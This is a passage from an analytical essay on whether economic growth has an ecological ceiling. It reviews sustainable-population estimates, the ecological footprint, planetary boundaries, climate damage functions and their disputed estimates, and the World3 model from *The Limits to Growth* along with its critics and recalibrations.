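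In the same paper, Dasgupta and colleagues make their own estimate of a sustainable population. In their model, output depends on labour and on a combined stock of natural and produced capital. They assume an overshoot ratio of 1.5 and divide the capital stock by it. They find that the Earth could support 3.3 billion people at $20,000 of output per person, or 9 billion at about $11,800 (in 2011 dollars at purchasing power parity). World output would be $66 trillion in the first case and $107 trillion in the second, compared with $120 trillion in 2019.

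The second combination conflicts with the impact inequality. If *α* does not change, as the paper assumes, sustainable output is $120 trillion divided by 1.5, or $80 trillion, whatever the population. Nine billion people would then have about $8,900 each. The model gives a higher figure because it substitutes extra labour for some of the missing capital without counting the extra demand on nature. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that their estimates are crude and meant only to show how one might approach such questions.

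Other researchers have started from energy, land or food. Lianos cites a 1994 estimate by Daily, Ehrlich and Ehrlich, who assumed that ecosystems could tolerate a total energy use of 6 terawatts. At 3 kilowatts per person, that is enough for 2 billion people. The same year, Pimentel and colleagues assumed that it takes half a hectare to feed one person and arrived at 3 billion. Pseiridis lists a figure of 3.4 billion from Gerten and colleagues (2020), who studied food production, but that figure applies to farming as it is now. Gerten and colleagues also found that better farming and changes in diet could feed about 10 billion people within the same environmental limits.

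Most of these estimates of how many people the Earth could support lie between 1 and 4 billion, which Pseiridis takes as strong evidence that the present population is too high. But several of them are based on the same footprint accounts, so they are not independent, and nearly all assume that technology, including how people farm and produce energy, stays the same.

### Disputes about the footprint

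The main objection to the footprint accounts is that the entire global overshoot comes from carbon dioxide, as Blomqvist and colleagues pointed out in 2013. The Global Footprint Network converts emissions into the area of forest needed to absorb them, and this hypothetical forest makes up about 60% of the total footprint. Without it, demand would be about 0.7 times regeneration. By the same accounts, an economy with no net carbon emissions could be almost one and a half times as large as today's without demand exceeding regeneration.

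Rees and Wackernagel, who developed the footprint in the 1990s, replied that carbon dioxide is a real waste product and that leaving it out would hide the largest part of the problem. They also regard the accounts as an underestimate. Pseiridis agrees, because the accounts omit other greenhouse gases and the needs of other species.

This is a good defence of the claim that people are overusing nature, but it is much less help in turning the ratio into a sustainable GDP. If most of the excess is carbon, cleaner energy could change the result quickly even if the economy stayed the same size.

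A second objection is that the accounts cannot detect overuse of cropland, because statisticians calculate both supply and demand from the same harvests. A farmer who gets higher yields by exhausting the soil therefore adds to measured biocapacity. Supporters answer, correctly, that the accounts record one year's use and do not forecast later harvests. A balanced footprint therefore would not guarantee a sustainable economy.

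Dasgupta calls adding up the biosphere a "heroic (read impossible!)" feat and uses the total only as a way of thinking about the problem. The exact ratio matters less to him than his claim that demand has exceeded regeneration since the 1970s. He considers this claim uncontroversial, which is too strong given the dispute about carbon.

### Planetary boundaries

Another approach avoids the adding-up problem by treating natural systems separately. In 2009 Rockström and colleagues proposed limits, called planetary boundaries, for nine processes that help keep the Earth in the condition of the Holocene, the relatively stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities.

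Researchers put each boundary at the safe end of the range of uncertainty, not at a tipping point. They do this because they know of no single threshold for some of the processes, and where they think one exists, they are unsure where it is. A zone of increasing risk lies beyond the boundary, followed by a high-risk zone. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk zone starts at 450, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*.

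The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) reviews the nine planetary boundaries every year, and its *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that the world has crossed seven of them. The readings below come from Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026), an online presentation of the results. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) also gives the zones.

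| Process | Reading in 2026 | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 426 parts per million of carbon dioxide; 3.1 watts of extra heating per square metre | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | 100 extinctions per million species a year; people take 21% of plant growth | High risk |
| Nutrient flows | 165 million tonnes of nitrogen and 18.2 million tonnes of phosphorus a year | High risk |
| Novel entities (plastics, synthetic chemicals) | No single measure | High risk |
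| Land use | 64% of original forest remains | Increasing risk |
| Fresh water | Disturbed river flows on 23% of land, disturbed soil moisture on 22% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | 2.85 on an index of the minerals that shells need | Increasing risk |
| Aerosols (airborne particles) | 0.06 difference in haze between the hemispheres | Within boundary |
| Ozone layer | 286 Dobson units | Within boundary |

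The number of planetary boundaries crossed rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015 and later to six, according to *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene*. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that all seven are now further beyond their limits than ever before, and that only the ozone layer and aerosols have improved over the past decade.

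Converting these readings into a limit on GDP gives a different answer for each process. The boundary for nitrogen is 62 million tonnes a year. If nitrogen use were proportional to GDP, the world would have to reduce output to 38% of its present level to stay within that boundary. The boundary for extinctions is 10 per million species a year, and the same method gives 10% of present output. The ozone layer would require no reduction.

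Environmental damage is not proportional to economic output, as the method assumes, so choosing the lowest figure would not solve the problem. Farming causes most nitrogen pollution but produces only a few per cent of world GDP. The ozone layer began to recover after governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it, while the world economy kept growing. Carbon dioxide doesn't fit the method either, because it accumulates in the atmosphere. Even a small economy that kept burning fossil fuels would eventually raise the concentration, while a much larger one with no net emissions would not.

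The boundaries have critics too. Some ecologists doubt that biodiversity has a global tipping point, and fertiliser that pollutes a lake in one country may do no harm in another where soils are poor. Defenders reply that a boundary marks rising risk, with or without a tipping point, and researchers have since added regional boundaries for several processes. Measurement is also a weakness, as Dasgupta notes, because scientists estimate extinction rates mostly from vertebrates, which make up less than 2% of described species. He calls the boundaries a possibly problematic concept but a useful classification.

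The limits also depend on value judgements about how much risk is acceptable and to whom. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023) proposes a rival set of limits, meant to prevent significant harm to people as well as to keep the planet stable. For climate and aerosols, protecting people requires a stricter limit than keeping the planet stable does. The world exceeds seven of the set's eight global limits.

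### Daly's optimal scale

If damage rises gradually, with no sharp threshold, a society has to decide how much of it is worth accepting. Herman Daly, an American ecological economist, made that decision central to his work. He argued that as an economy grows, it takes over more of the ecosystem that contains it. People satisfy their most urgent needs first, so each addition to output brings a smaller benefit than the last, while the accompanying loss of nature does more harm. The optimal scale is the size at which the extra benefit equals the extra harm. Daly called growth beyond that point "uneconomic".

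The optimal scale can be well below the sustainable maximum. Suppose each tonne of fish left in the island's sea is worth $100 a year to the islanders, because the fish keep a reef healthy and the reef protects the coast from storms. A tonne of caught fish still sells for $1,000. The total value is then 1,000 *G*(*S*) + 100 *S*, which is highest when the stock is 625,000 tonnes and the catch is 93,750 tonnes. Compared with fishing at the maximum sustainable yield, the islanders lose $6.25 million a year in fish and gain $12.5 million in protection. GDP falls, since nobody pays for the protection, but the islanders are better off. If each tonne in the sea were worth $400 or more, the islanders would do best not to fish at all.

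Finding the real-world equivalent of that $100 is difficult. Many economists would tax environmental damage and let the total size of the economy follow from people's choices. Daly thought that prices could allocate resources well but could not set the right total, which he wanted governments to limit directly. Lianos quotes his proposals, which include government auctions of quotas for resource extraction but also go well beyond environmental policy, to tradable birth licences and upper and lower limits on incomes.

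Daly called the result a steady-state economy. Population and capital stay constant, as in Mill's stationary state, and the throughput needed to maintain them is low enough for ecosystems to supply and absorb. His definition does not limit GDP itself, so output could still grow if people got more value from the same throughput.

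## How environmental damage lowers output before a ceiling is reached

An economy that exceeds its sustainable maximum starts to lose output long before it reaches a physical ceiling. Heat slows work, drought cuts harvests, storms destroy roads, and low rivers delay ships and leave power stations short of cooling water. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet on the costs of climate change, lists these losses alongside indirect ones such as more expensive insurance and broken supply chains. But warmer winters save heating fuel and prevent some deaths from cold. Some costs, such as extra electricity for cooling, last as long as the new climate does. Others arise once, such as the cost of moving a firm away from a rising sea. These one-time costs are higher if the climate changes quickly, because people have to abandon buildings and machines before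 they wear out.

### The damage function

Economists summarise the net effect in a damage function, an equation that gives the share of output lost at each level of warming. The best-known one belongs to DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that the American economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. The United States and other governments have used it to put a price on carbon emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, give the general form as

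*Ω* = *ψ*₁*T* + *ψ*₂*T*²,

where *T* is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. In the working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus set *ψ*₁ to zero and *ψ*₂ to 0.003467. The model then multiplies output by 1 − *Ω*. The loss is 1.4% of output at 2°C, 3.1% at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. Because the temperature is squared, each degree costs more than the one before. The first degree takes 0.35% of output and the third takes 1.7%.

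Of the 3.1% loss of output at 3°C of warming, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies and 1 point comes from a study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state. The remaining half point is a judgement about effects that nobody has yet measured reliably. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that the equation is not suited to warming above 4°C. If applied beyond that range, it implies that output would not fall by half until warming reached 12°C.

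### Damage to the level of output and to its growth

Suppose a hot year lowers a country's output by 1%. If output returns to its old path the next year, once the temperature is back to normal, growth is one percentage point lower in the hot year and about one point higher in the next, and the loss is temporary. Economists call this a level effect. If growth only returns to its normal rate, output stays 1% below its old path permanently, which economists call a growth effect. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* explains that if the temperature rises permanently, a growth effect makes the gap widen indefinitely.

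*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses two estimates from the same literature review, one of how warming affects the level of output and one of how it affects growth. At 3°C, output is 2.1% lower under the level estimate, and annual growth is about 0.6 percentage points lower under the growth estimate. The table applies these estimates to an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year from 2025, with warming that reaches 3°C in 2100 and stays there.

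| Damage | Output in 2100 (2025 = 100) | Loss in 2100 | Output in 2175 | Loss in 2175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 442 | | 1,950 | |
| Level loss that rises to 2.1% by 2100 | 432 | 2% | 1,909 | 2% |
| Growth loss that rises steadily to 0.6 points by 2100 | 354 | 20% | 1,004 | 48% |
| Growth loss of 0.6 points from the start | 284 | 36% | 805 | 59% |

For the same temperature, the loss after 75 years is roughly ten times as large if damage reduces the growth rate by a gradually increasing amount as it is if damage reduces only the level of output. Even with the larger loss, the economy more than triples.

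Warming can also increase growth in colder countries while reducing it in hotter ones. In a widely cited 2015 estimate, productivity peaks at an average temperature of about 13°C. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) includes this estimate among its damage functions.

### Estimates of the loss from warming

Nordhaus first estimated that 3°C of warming would reduce world GDP by 1–2%, a figure he called an "informed hunch" in 1991, according to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*. The damage coefficient in the current version of DICE, his climate-economy model, is almost twice that of the 2016 version, but the projected losses are still modest. Under current policies, the model projects 3.6°C of warming and a 4.4% loss of output in 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus also try a damage function from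 another literature review, in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 9%.

Higher figures come from models that start with physical effects, such as changes in crop yields or sea level, and translate them into money. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues, 2023) uses damage functions of this kind and estimates a loss of 10–12% of GDP by 2100 with 3°C of warming. The estimate excludes health, biodiversity and tipping points.

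By far the largest current estimate comes from Bilal and Känzig's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2026), which found that 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by over 20% in the long run. Earlier statistical studies mostly measured how a country's output responds to that country's own temperature. Bilal and Känzig instead measured how world GDP per person changed in the years after global average temperature departed from its trend because of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and other natural causes. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a fluctuation scaled up to 1°C lowered GDP by 14% after six years (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%). In data for 43 countries going back to 1860, the drop was 18% after five years.

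Such a fluctuation partly fades, leaving the world about half a degree warmer for several years. To estimate the effect of a permanent 1°C rise, Bilal and Känzig divided the cumulative response of GDP by that of temperature and got a loss of 22% in the shorter dataset and 34% in the longer one. They also built a growth model in which warming harms productivity and people invest less as a result. In this model, if the world warms by a further 2°C between 2024 and 2100, to 3°C above preindustrial levels, GDP per person in 2100 is 53% lower than it would be without that warming, with a confidence interval of 29% to 77%. They assumed that warming lowers the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate, because this was the more cautious assumption.

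Bilal and Känzig estimate that warming since 1960 had reduced the world's annual growth rate by a third by 2019. World growth was no slower in the 2010s than in the 1980s, so if the estimate is right, underlying growth must have sped up enough to offset the effect of warming. That is possible, but there is little independent evidence of it.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of PIK published another high estimate in *Nature* in 2024, which the journal has since retracted. They projected that climate change would reduce income by 19% within 26 years and world GDP by 62% by 2100. Retraction Watch (2025) describes two critiques published in August 2025. One traced much of the result to faulty economic data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the loss in 2100 fell to roughly 23%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Retracts Influential Climate‑Economy Study Over Major Data, Method Flaws*. The other,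 by the mathematician Christof Schötz, argued that the paper treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were, and that correcting this made the results statistically insignificant.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) reports that the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because *Nature* judged the necessary changes too large for a correction. Their revised analysis, which they planned to resubmit, gives a loss of 17% after 26 years instead of 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. Schötz says it still ignores many of the correlations. By then, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had already updated its climate scenarios using the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

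### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of the damage from warming differ most between studies of local temperature and studies of global temperature. When Bilal and Känzig applied their method to each country's local temperature, a permanent 1°C rise cost only about 3% of GDP, in line with earlier work, and the effect was not statistically significant. Studies of local temperature compare countries within the same year, so anything that affects all of them at once drops out of the comparison. This usefully removes world recessions, but it also removes any harm that a warmer ocean does everywhere through storms, droughts and extreme rain. Bilal and Känzig attribute about half of the effect they find for global temperature to such extreme events.

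Bilal and Känzig's alternative to local studies uses global temperature, which provides far fewer observations. There is only one global temperature each year, so the years from 1960 to 2019 provide just 60, however many countries are in the data. An oil crisis or a financial crash that happened to follow a warm year could distort the result. Bilal and Känzig control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates and get similar results in several periods, which makes a coincidence less likely. They have a good case that local studies miss something important, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

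All of these statistical estimates of the effects of a lasting change in climate are also based on temporary changes in weather. Long-run damage could be smaller than they suggest, because a farmer who loses a crop in one hot summer may switch to a hardier variety if every summer is hot. It could also be larger, because a reservoir that can supply a city through one dry year will run out if the drought lasts for twenty. Bilal and Känzig find similar effects in early and recent periods and conclude that adaptation has not played a major role so far. They accept that an unprecedented increase in adaptation would make actual damage smaller than their estimate.

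More detailed weather data can also change estimates of the damage. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 study of 1,659 regions, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner accounted for some seasons warming more than others. This lowered projected mid-century growth by a further 0.052 percentage points a year, about 16% of the damage that the usual method gives.

Damage from tipping points is the hardest to estimate because past data contain few or no examples of them. The 1% of output that DICE adds for them comes from modelling, and the model's quadratic damage curve has no sudden jumps.

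### The cost of ecosystem collapse

A damage function can use the loss of nature as its input instead of temperature. The World Bank's *The Economic Case for Nature* (2021) modelled a world in which three of nature's services collapse: pollination by wild insects and other animals, the supply of fish from the sea, and timber from native forests. World GDP in 2030 would be $2.7 trillion (2.3%) lower than in the baseline scenario. In some of the poorest countries, the loss could reach 10%.

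For the world as a whole, 2.3% is less than one year of normal growth. The World Bank calls its estimate conservative because it covers so few services. It omits even basic ones such as soil formation. The model assumes the collapse and calculates its cost, so it does not estimate how likely a collapse is. A figure for a single year also cannot show whether the damage would keep growing.

### The actuaries' figure of 50%

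*Planetary Solvency*, a 2025 report by climate scientists and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, warned that the world economy could lose 50% of GDP between 2070 and 2090 without immediate action. This is the most alarming of the widely quoted figures. The actuaries argue, with some justification, that conventional models leave out too many serious risks. According to Altiorem's summary, *Planetary solvency*, they list published estimates of the loss by 2100 that range from 2% to 44%.

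IEMA's *Climate crisis could wipe 50% off global GDP* explains that the 50% figure comes from an adaptation of reverse stress testing, in which an insurer starts by assuming it has failed and works back to the conditions that would cause the failure. The actuaries assumed 3°C of warming by 2100 and argued that, when possible losses cover a wide range, a prudent planner should take the highest. That is a sensible rule for deciding how much risk to accept, but it does not produce a central forecast, and the figure has no probability attached. The institute's own summary uses both "loss" and "contraction" for the figure, so it is unclear whether GDP would be half of what it would otherwise have been or half its earlier level.

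The institute has since had to clarify a different part of the report, a table that sorts possible outcomes into categories by severity. Readers had taken it as a prediction that 3°C of warming by 2050 would kill more than 4 billion people, but the table doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is. The institute says a full risk assessment would also have to do that.

### Whether output could end up below today's level

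Nearly all of these losses are measured against a growing baseline. If output would otherwise be about four times its 2025 level in 2100, as the OECD's slowing growth rates suggest, damage would have to exceed 75% of that output to leave the world economy smaller than it was in 2025.

| Estimate | Loss in 2100 at about 3°C | Output in 2100 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.1% | 3.9 |
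| van der Wijst and colleagues | 10–12% | 3.5–3.6 |
| Bilal and Känzig, lower bound | 29% | 2.8 |
| Bilal and Känzig, central estimate | 53% | 1.9 |
| Bilal and Känzig, upper bound | 77% | 0.9 |

No credible central estimate of the damage puts world GDP in 2100 below today's level. Even the 62% loss in the retracted paper would have left it about 50% higher. Only the upper end of Bilal and Känzig's range puts it lower, and even that would not if underlying growth were faster. If underlying growth averaged less than 1% a year, however, their central estimate would also put GDP below today's level.

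A temporary fall in output is much more plausible. A British forum on financial risk suggested that firms could consider a scenario in which a combined climate and nature shock shrinks world GDP by 15–20% over five years, according to Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan*. After a 20% fall, an economy growing by 2% a year would need about 11 years to regain its previous peak.

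### Bending the path without capping it

If undamaged output grows at the rate *g*, output after a level loss *Ω* grows at

*g* − (d*Ω*/d*t*)/(1 − *Ω*).

The drag on growth therefore depends on how fast damage is rising. Under the DICE function, at 3°C of warming and with temperatures rising by 0.03°C a year, the drag is 0.06 percentage points, which lowers growth from 2% to 1.94%. At that pace of warming, the drag would cancel growth of 2% only once the world was more than 15°C warmer, far outside the function's meaningful range. Bilal and Känzig's central estimate implies a much stronger drag, about one percentage point a year until 2100. In both cases growth recovers after the temperature stops rising, though output stays on a lower path. Climate Interactive's *En‑ROADS June 2023* (2023) describes a climate simulator in which the world economy still grows strongly with damage included,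 but more slowly than without it.

A growth effect is more dangerous because it slows growth for as long as the world stays warm. An economy with 2% underlying growth that loses 0.6 percentage points still grows by 1.4% a year. But if ageing and slower innovation had already reduced underlying growth to 0.5%, the same loss would make output shrink by 0.1% a year.

These models cannot rule out an ecological ceiling, because they assume that productivity rises for reasons unrelated to nature and that damage removes a percentage of output. DICE does imply a non-ecological maximum for world output, because it assumes that population approaches 10.8 billion and that productivity growth fades towards zero. If capital keeps pace with output, world output levels off at roughly 40 times its 2020 level after several centuries. Under the model's damage function, 3°C of warming would lower this maximum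 by about 3%.

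## World3: how delays turn a limit into overshoot and collapse

In World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), industrial output usually rises to a peak and then collapses, whereas in DICE, damage from warming slows an economy that keeps growing for centuries. Growth in World3 uses up the resources, soil and clean environment that later output depends on, and the effects appear too late for growth to slow smoothly.

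World3 has five sectors connected by about a hundred causal links: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. The model tracks industrial output, food, and services such as health and education, so its results are not forecasts of GDP. It treats the world as a single region, with one number for all non-renewable resources, from oil to copper, and another for all lasting pollution. Dennis Meadows's team built World3 from a simpler model by Jay Forrester. Forrester founded system dynamics, a method of simulating systems in which effects feed back on their causes.

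### The capital loop

Factories and machines produce output, people invest part of it in more factories and machines, and output grows. This is a positive feedback loop, in which growth causes more growth. Population has a similar loop through births. Negative loops counteract growth. The most important one in the original results works through the cost of extracting resources.

Suppose the world has industrial capital worth *K*, and people need a share *f* of it for mines, wells and refineries. The rest yields a dollar of output a year for every *v* dollars of capital, so output is (1 − *f*)*K*/*v*. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and a share *d* of capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

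*s*(1 − *f*)/*v* − *d*.

This example uses round numbers for illustration: *v* = 3, *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.05. When *f*, the share of capital needed for extraction, is 5%, capital grows by 4.5% a year. As people exhaust the best deposits and turn to poorer ones, *f* rises. At 50%, investment only replaces what wears out, and at 75% capital shrinks by 2.5% a year.

Output can fall even earlier. If *f* rises from 30% to 32% in a year, capital still grows by about 2%, but output falls by about 1% because a larger share of the capital is used to extract raw materials. The rise in *f* therefore turns growth into decline while plenty of the resource is still in the ground.

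The calculation and World3 both hold *v* constant. Donella Meadows, one of the book's authors, later listed this among the assumptions she doubted most.

### Why a late signal causes overshoot

A small example shows what delay adds. A town draws water from an underground reservoir that rain refills at 100 units a year. Use starts at 50 units and grows by 4% a year. The townspeople let it grow as long as the latest report puts use below 100, and cut it by 4% a year when the report puts it above 100. If reports are immediate, use reaches 100 after 17 years and stays there. If every report is ten years old, this happens instead:

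| Years after use reaches 100 | Use with immediate reports | Use with ten-year-old reports | Water missing from the reservoir (late reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 122 | 54 |
| 10 | 100 | 149 | 230 |
| 15 | 100 | 122 | 406 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 459 |
| 30 | 100 | 67 | 283 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 108 |

The town keeps growing for ten years after it passes the limit, and then keeps cutting for ten years after use has returned to the sustainable level. A reservoir of 1,000 units does not run dry, although it is still 108 units short when the next overshoot begins. A reservoir of 200 units runs dry after a little over nine years, before the first warning arrives. Use then drops overnight from 145 units to 100, the amount the rain supplies.

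If *F* is the yearly refill, *g* the growth rate and *D* the delay, the town overdraws by roughly *FgD*² in total. Halving the growth rate therefore roughly halves the overdraft, and halving the delay cuts it by about three quarters. The 1972 book compares this to driving, where a driver who reacts slowly is safe only at low speed.

Several of the delays in World3 are long. A newborn will not have children for about 15 years, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below the replacement level. Some pollutants take 20 years to harm people's health. Building capital or moving it between sectors also takes time. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) describes a much simpler model of resources and waste that settles at a steady state, but the proof assumes that growth responds to waste instantly, and delays could destabilise the steady state.

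### What ends growth in each run

The standard run assumes that people keep behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. In 1970 the model world still has about 95% of its 1900 resource stock, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industry keeps growing, and extracting resources takes a growing share of capital, until investment can no longer replace the capital that wears out. Industrial output then collapses. Farms and hospitals have come to depend on industrial goods such as fertiliser and medical equipment, so food and services decline too. Population keeps rising for a while because of its age structure, until hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

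Doubling the resources gives industry a few more years of growth, until pollution exceeds what the environment can absorb, harvests fall and the death rate jumps. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) puts the peak of industrial output at 2010 in the original standard run and 2025 with doubled resources. The formula for exponential expiration time would suggest a delay of about 15 years. If use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts 60 years, and a 500-year supply lasts 76.

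Meadows's team then added one technical improvement after another, most of them starting in 1975:

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Depletion of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts their use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
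| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| Both doubled yields and perfect birth control | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution together, before 2100 |

Each improvement removes one limit and lets the economy grow until it meets another. When yields double, for example, industry soon produces four times as much, which cancels the fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output.

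To get a stable world, the team had to weaken the positive feedback loops that drive growth. Families choose to have fewer children, so that births match deaths, and investment only replaces capital that wears out. These two changes alone prevent overshoot, but resource shortages still eventually reduce output. The stabilised run therefore also includes recycling, pollution control and a shift of spending from industrial goods to food, health and education. In this run, people choose to end growth at a level that the model's environment can support until at least 2100. This level is World3's estimate of a sustainable maximum, and the other runs peak temporarily above what the model world can maintain.

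*The Limits to Growth* says that none of its runs is a prediction, and it omits the vertical scales from its graphs to discourage readers from taking exact values from them. But it also says that growth would certainly stop within a century if the system did not change, which is a prediction in the ordinary sense.

### Critics, replies and revisions

William Nordhaus, who later developed DICE, published the best-known early attack, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", in 1973. It formally targeted Forrester's earlier model, but much of the criticism also applied to World3 (Bardi, *The Limits to Growth Revisited*, 2011). Nordhaus claimed that Forrester had based none of the model's variables or equations on real-world evidence. Branderhorst's Harvard thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), calls this incorrect, because Forrester used historical data to set numerical values. Forrester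 and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had examined equations in isolation and ignored the feedback between them.

Nordhaus's argument about forecasting was stronger. MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), an article otherwise hostile to him, quotes his objection to Forrester's incorrect forecast that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990. But in an interview published in Spanish in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus credited the MIT researchers with building the first global model and with making explicit and quantitative what people had understood only impressionistically. When the second book appeared, Nordhaus (1992) made his own estimate of how much limited resources slow growth.

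*Models of Doom*, a 1973 critique by a group at the University of Sussex, found that the model's results depended heavily on a few assumptions, which the group considered too pessimistic. It also found that the model gave too little weight to people's ability to invent solutions. Meadows's team replied that the critics had applied small-scale reasoning to a large-scale problem and had offered no alternative model of how growth and resources interact. The team could also point out that most of its own runs with more resources and cleaner technology still ended in collapse.

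That last reply does not fully answer the objection about technology. Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker of Resources for the Future told the US Congress in 1973 that the modellers had biased the results by letting pollution, capital and population grow exponentially while technology improved, if at all, in single steps. The arithmetic supports them. If industry grows by 4% a year, a one-time fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output is used up in 35 years. If pollution per unit instead fell by 4% every year, total pollution would never rise. Limiting technology to single steps therefore made it almost certain that growth would outpace it in the model.

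The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected that World3 had no prices, so scarcity could not lead people to use less, look for more or find substitutes. However far substitution can go, leaving it out clearly biases the standard run towards collapse. Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, replies that actual prices and taxes do not reflect the full social costs of pollution and depletion. She cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including costs that users do not pay, equal 6.4% of world GDP. Her reply defends the pollution runs well but the standard run much less well, because mines and oil wells have owners who gain from scarcity.

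According to *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013), World3 was so sensitive to some parameters that the team had to tune them to get the published results. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, later repeated the parameter changes that critics had proposed. The changes altered the model's paths considerably but did not prevent overshoot and collapse.

Researchers at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina objected instead that the catastrophe had already happened for the poor majority of humanity. In their own model, published in 1976, a more equal world could meet everyone's basic needs, and they concluded that the real limits were social and political.

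*Beyond the Limits* (1992) recalibrated World3 with two more decades of data and concluded that humanity was already in overshoot. The 30-year update in 2004 revised the model again, adding measures of human welfare and the ecological footprint, along with technology that adapts to problems as they arise. By then, fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Jørgen Randers, a co-author, had come to expect growth to end because of pollution, especially greenhouse gases, rather than scarcity.

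The 2004 version also partly met Kneese and Riker's objection. In its "comprehensive technology" run, technology improves by 4% a year, and its rising cost causes a moderate decline but no collapse. Herrington considers such progress highly optimistic by historical standards, and world output per unit of energy has risen by only about 1.1% a year. Still, collapse in World3 depends on the assumed pace of technical progress as well as on the existence of limits.

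### How the runs compare with later data

In 2008, 2012 and 2014, Turner compared three of the 1972 runs with observed data. The standard run fitted best each time, ahead of the comprehensive technology and stabilised runs.

Herrington repeated the comparison with the 2004 version of World3 and data available in 2019. She added the run with doubled resources and compared ten variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food, industrial output, services, pollution, non-renewable resources, human welfare and the ecological footprint. In her thesis, published under her earlier name, Branderhorst, she had expected the standard run to fit best again, but it came third. The table shows how far each run is from the most recent data for some of the variables, with a minus sign where the model is too low.

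| Variable | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Industrial output per person (two measures) | −11%, +3% | −7%, +13% | −6%, +13% | −9%, +2% |
| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Ecological footprint | +15% | +19% | +18% | +13% |
| Times closest to the data, out of ten variables | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

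The counts in the last row add up to more than ten because Herrington counted each tie once for every run involved. For two variables, no run met her criteria.

Most of the gaps between the data and the model are small, partly because of the method. Where the two used different units, Herrington scaled the data to match the model in 1990, so the comparison shows only how far they diverged after that year. She also scaled the welfare and footprint data to the model's values.

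The runs match the data less well on direction of change, especially the standard run. Herrington's figures for the last five years of each series imply that food per person was already falling in all four runs, while the actual food supply was rising. In the standard run, welfare was also falling and industrial output per person had almost stopped growing, though both were still rising in reality. Herrington cautions that rates of change over such short periods are volatile, and that a variable that barely moves can produce a huge percentage error. But a model of overshoot is useful mainly for its turning points, and the standard run had already passed some that the world had not reached.

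In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) tried to improve World3's fit by adjusting 35 of its parameters. A computer varied these repeatedly to match eight data series covering up to 50 years. Since nobody can measure "pollution" or "resources" as World3 defines them, the researchers substituted carbon dioxide concentration and fossil fuel consumption.

The combined error fell 18%, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. The error for industrial output fell by two fifths, but the error for human welfare doubled. In the recalibrated run, industrial output peaks at about the present, and resource depletion causes a general collapse that begins between 2024 and 2030. Food and population peak a few years later than in the standard run, and pollution peaks about 50 years later, near the end of the century. The paper is inconsistent about whether the pollution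 peak is higher or lower than in the standard run.

Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution has an effect rises from 20 years to more than 110. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry falls from ten years to about six months. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. Nebel and colleagues also report that the lifetime of industrial capital rises from 2 years to 15, but the 2-year figure looks like an error, since the economy in the original runs could hardly have grown as it did if its machines wore out that quickly. The automatic search that produced these values was probably compensating for faults in the model's structure or for poor substitutes in the data.

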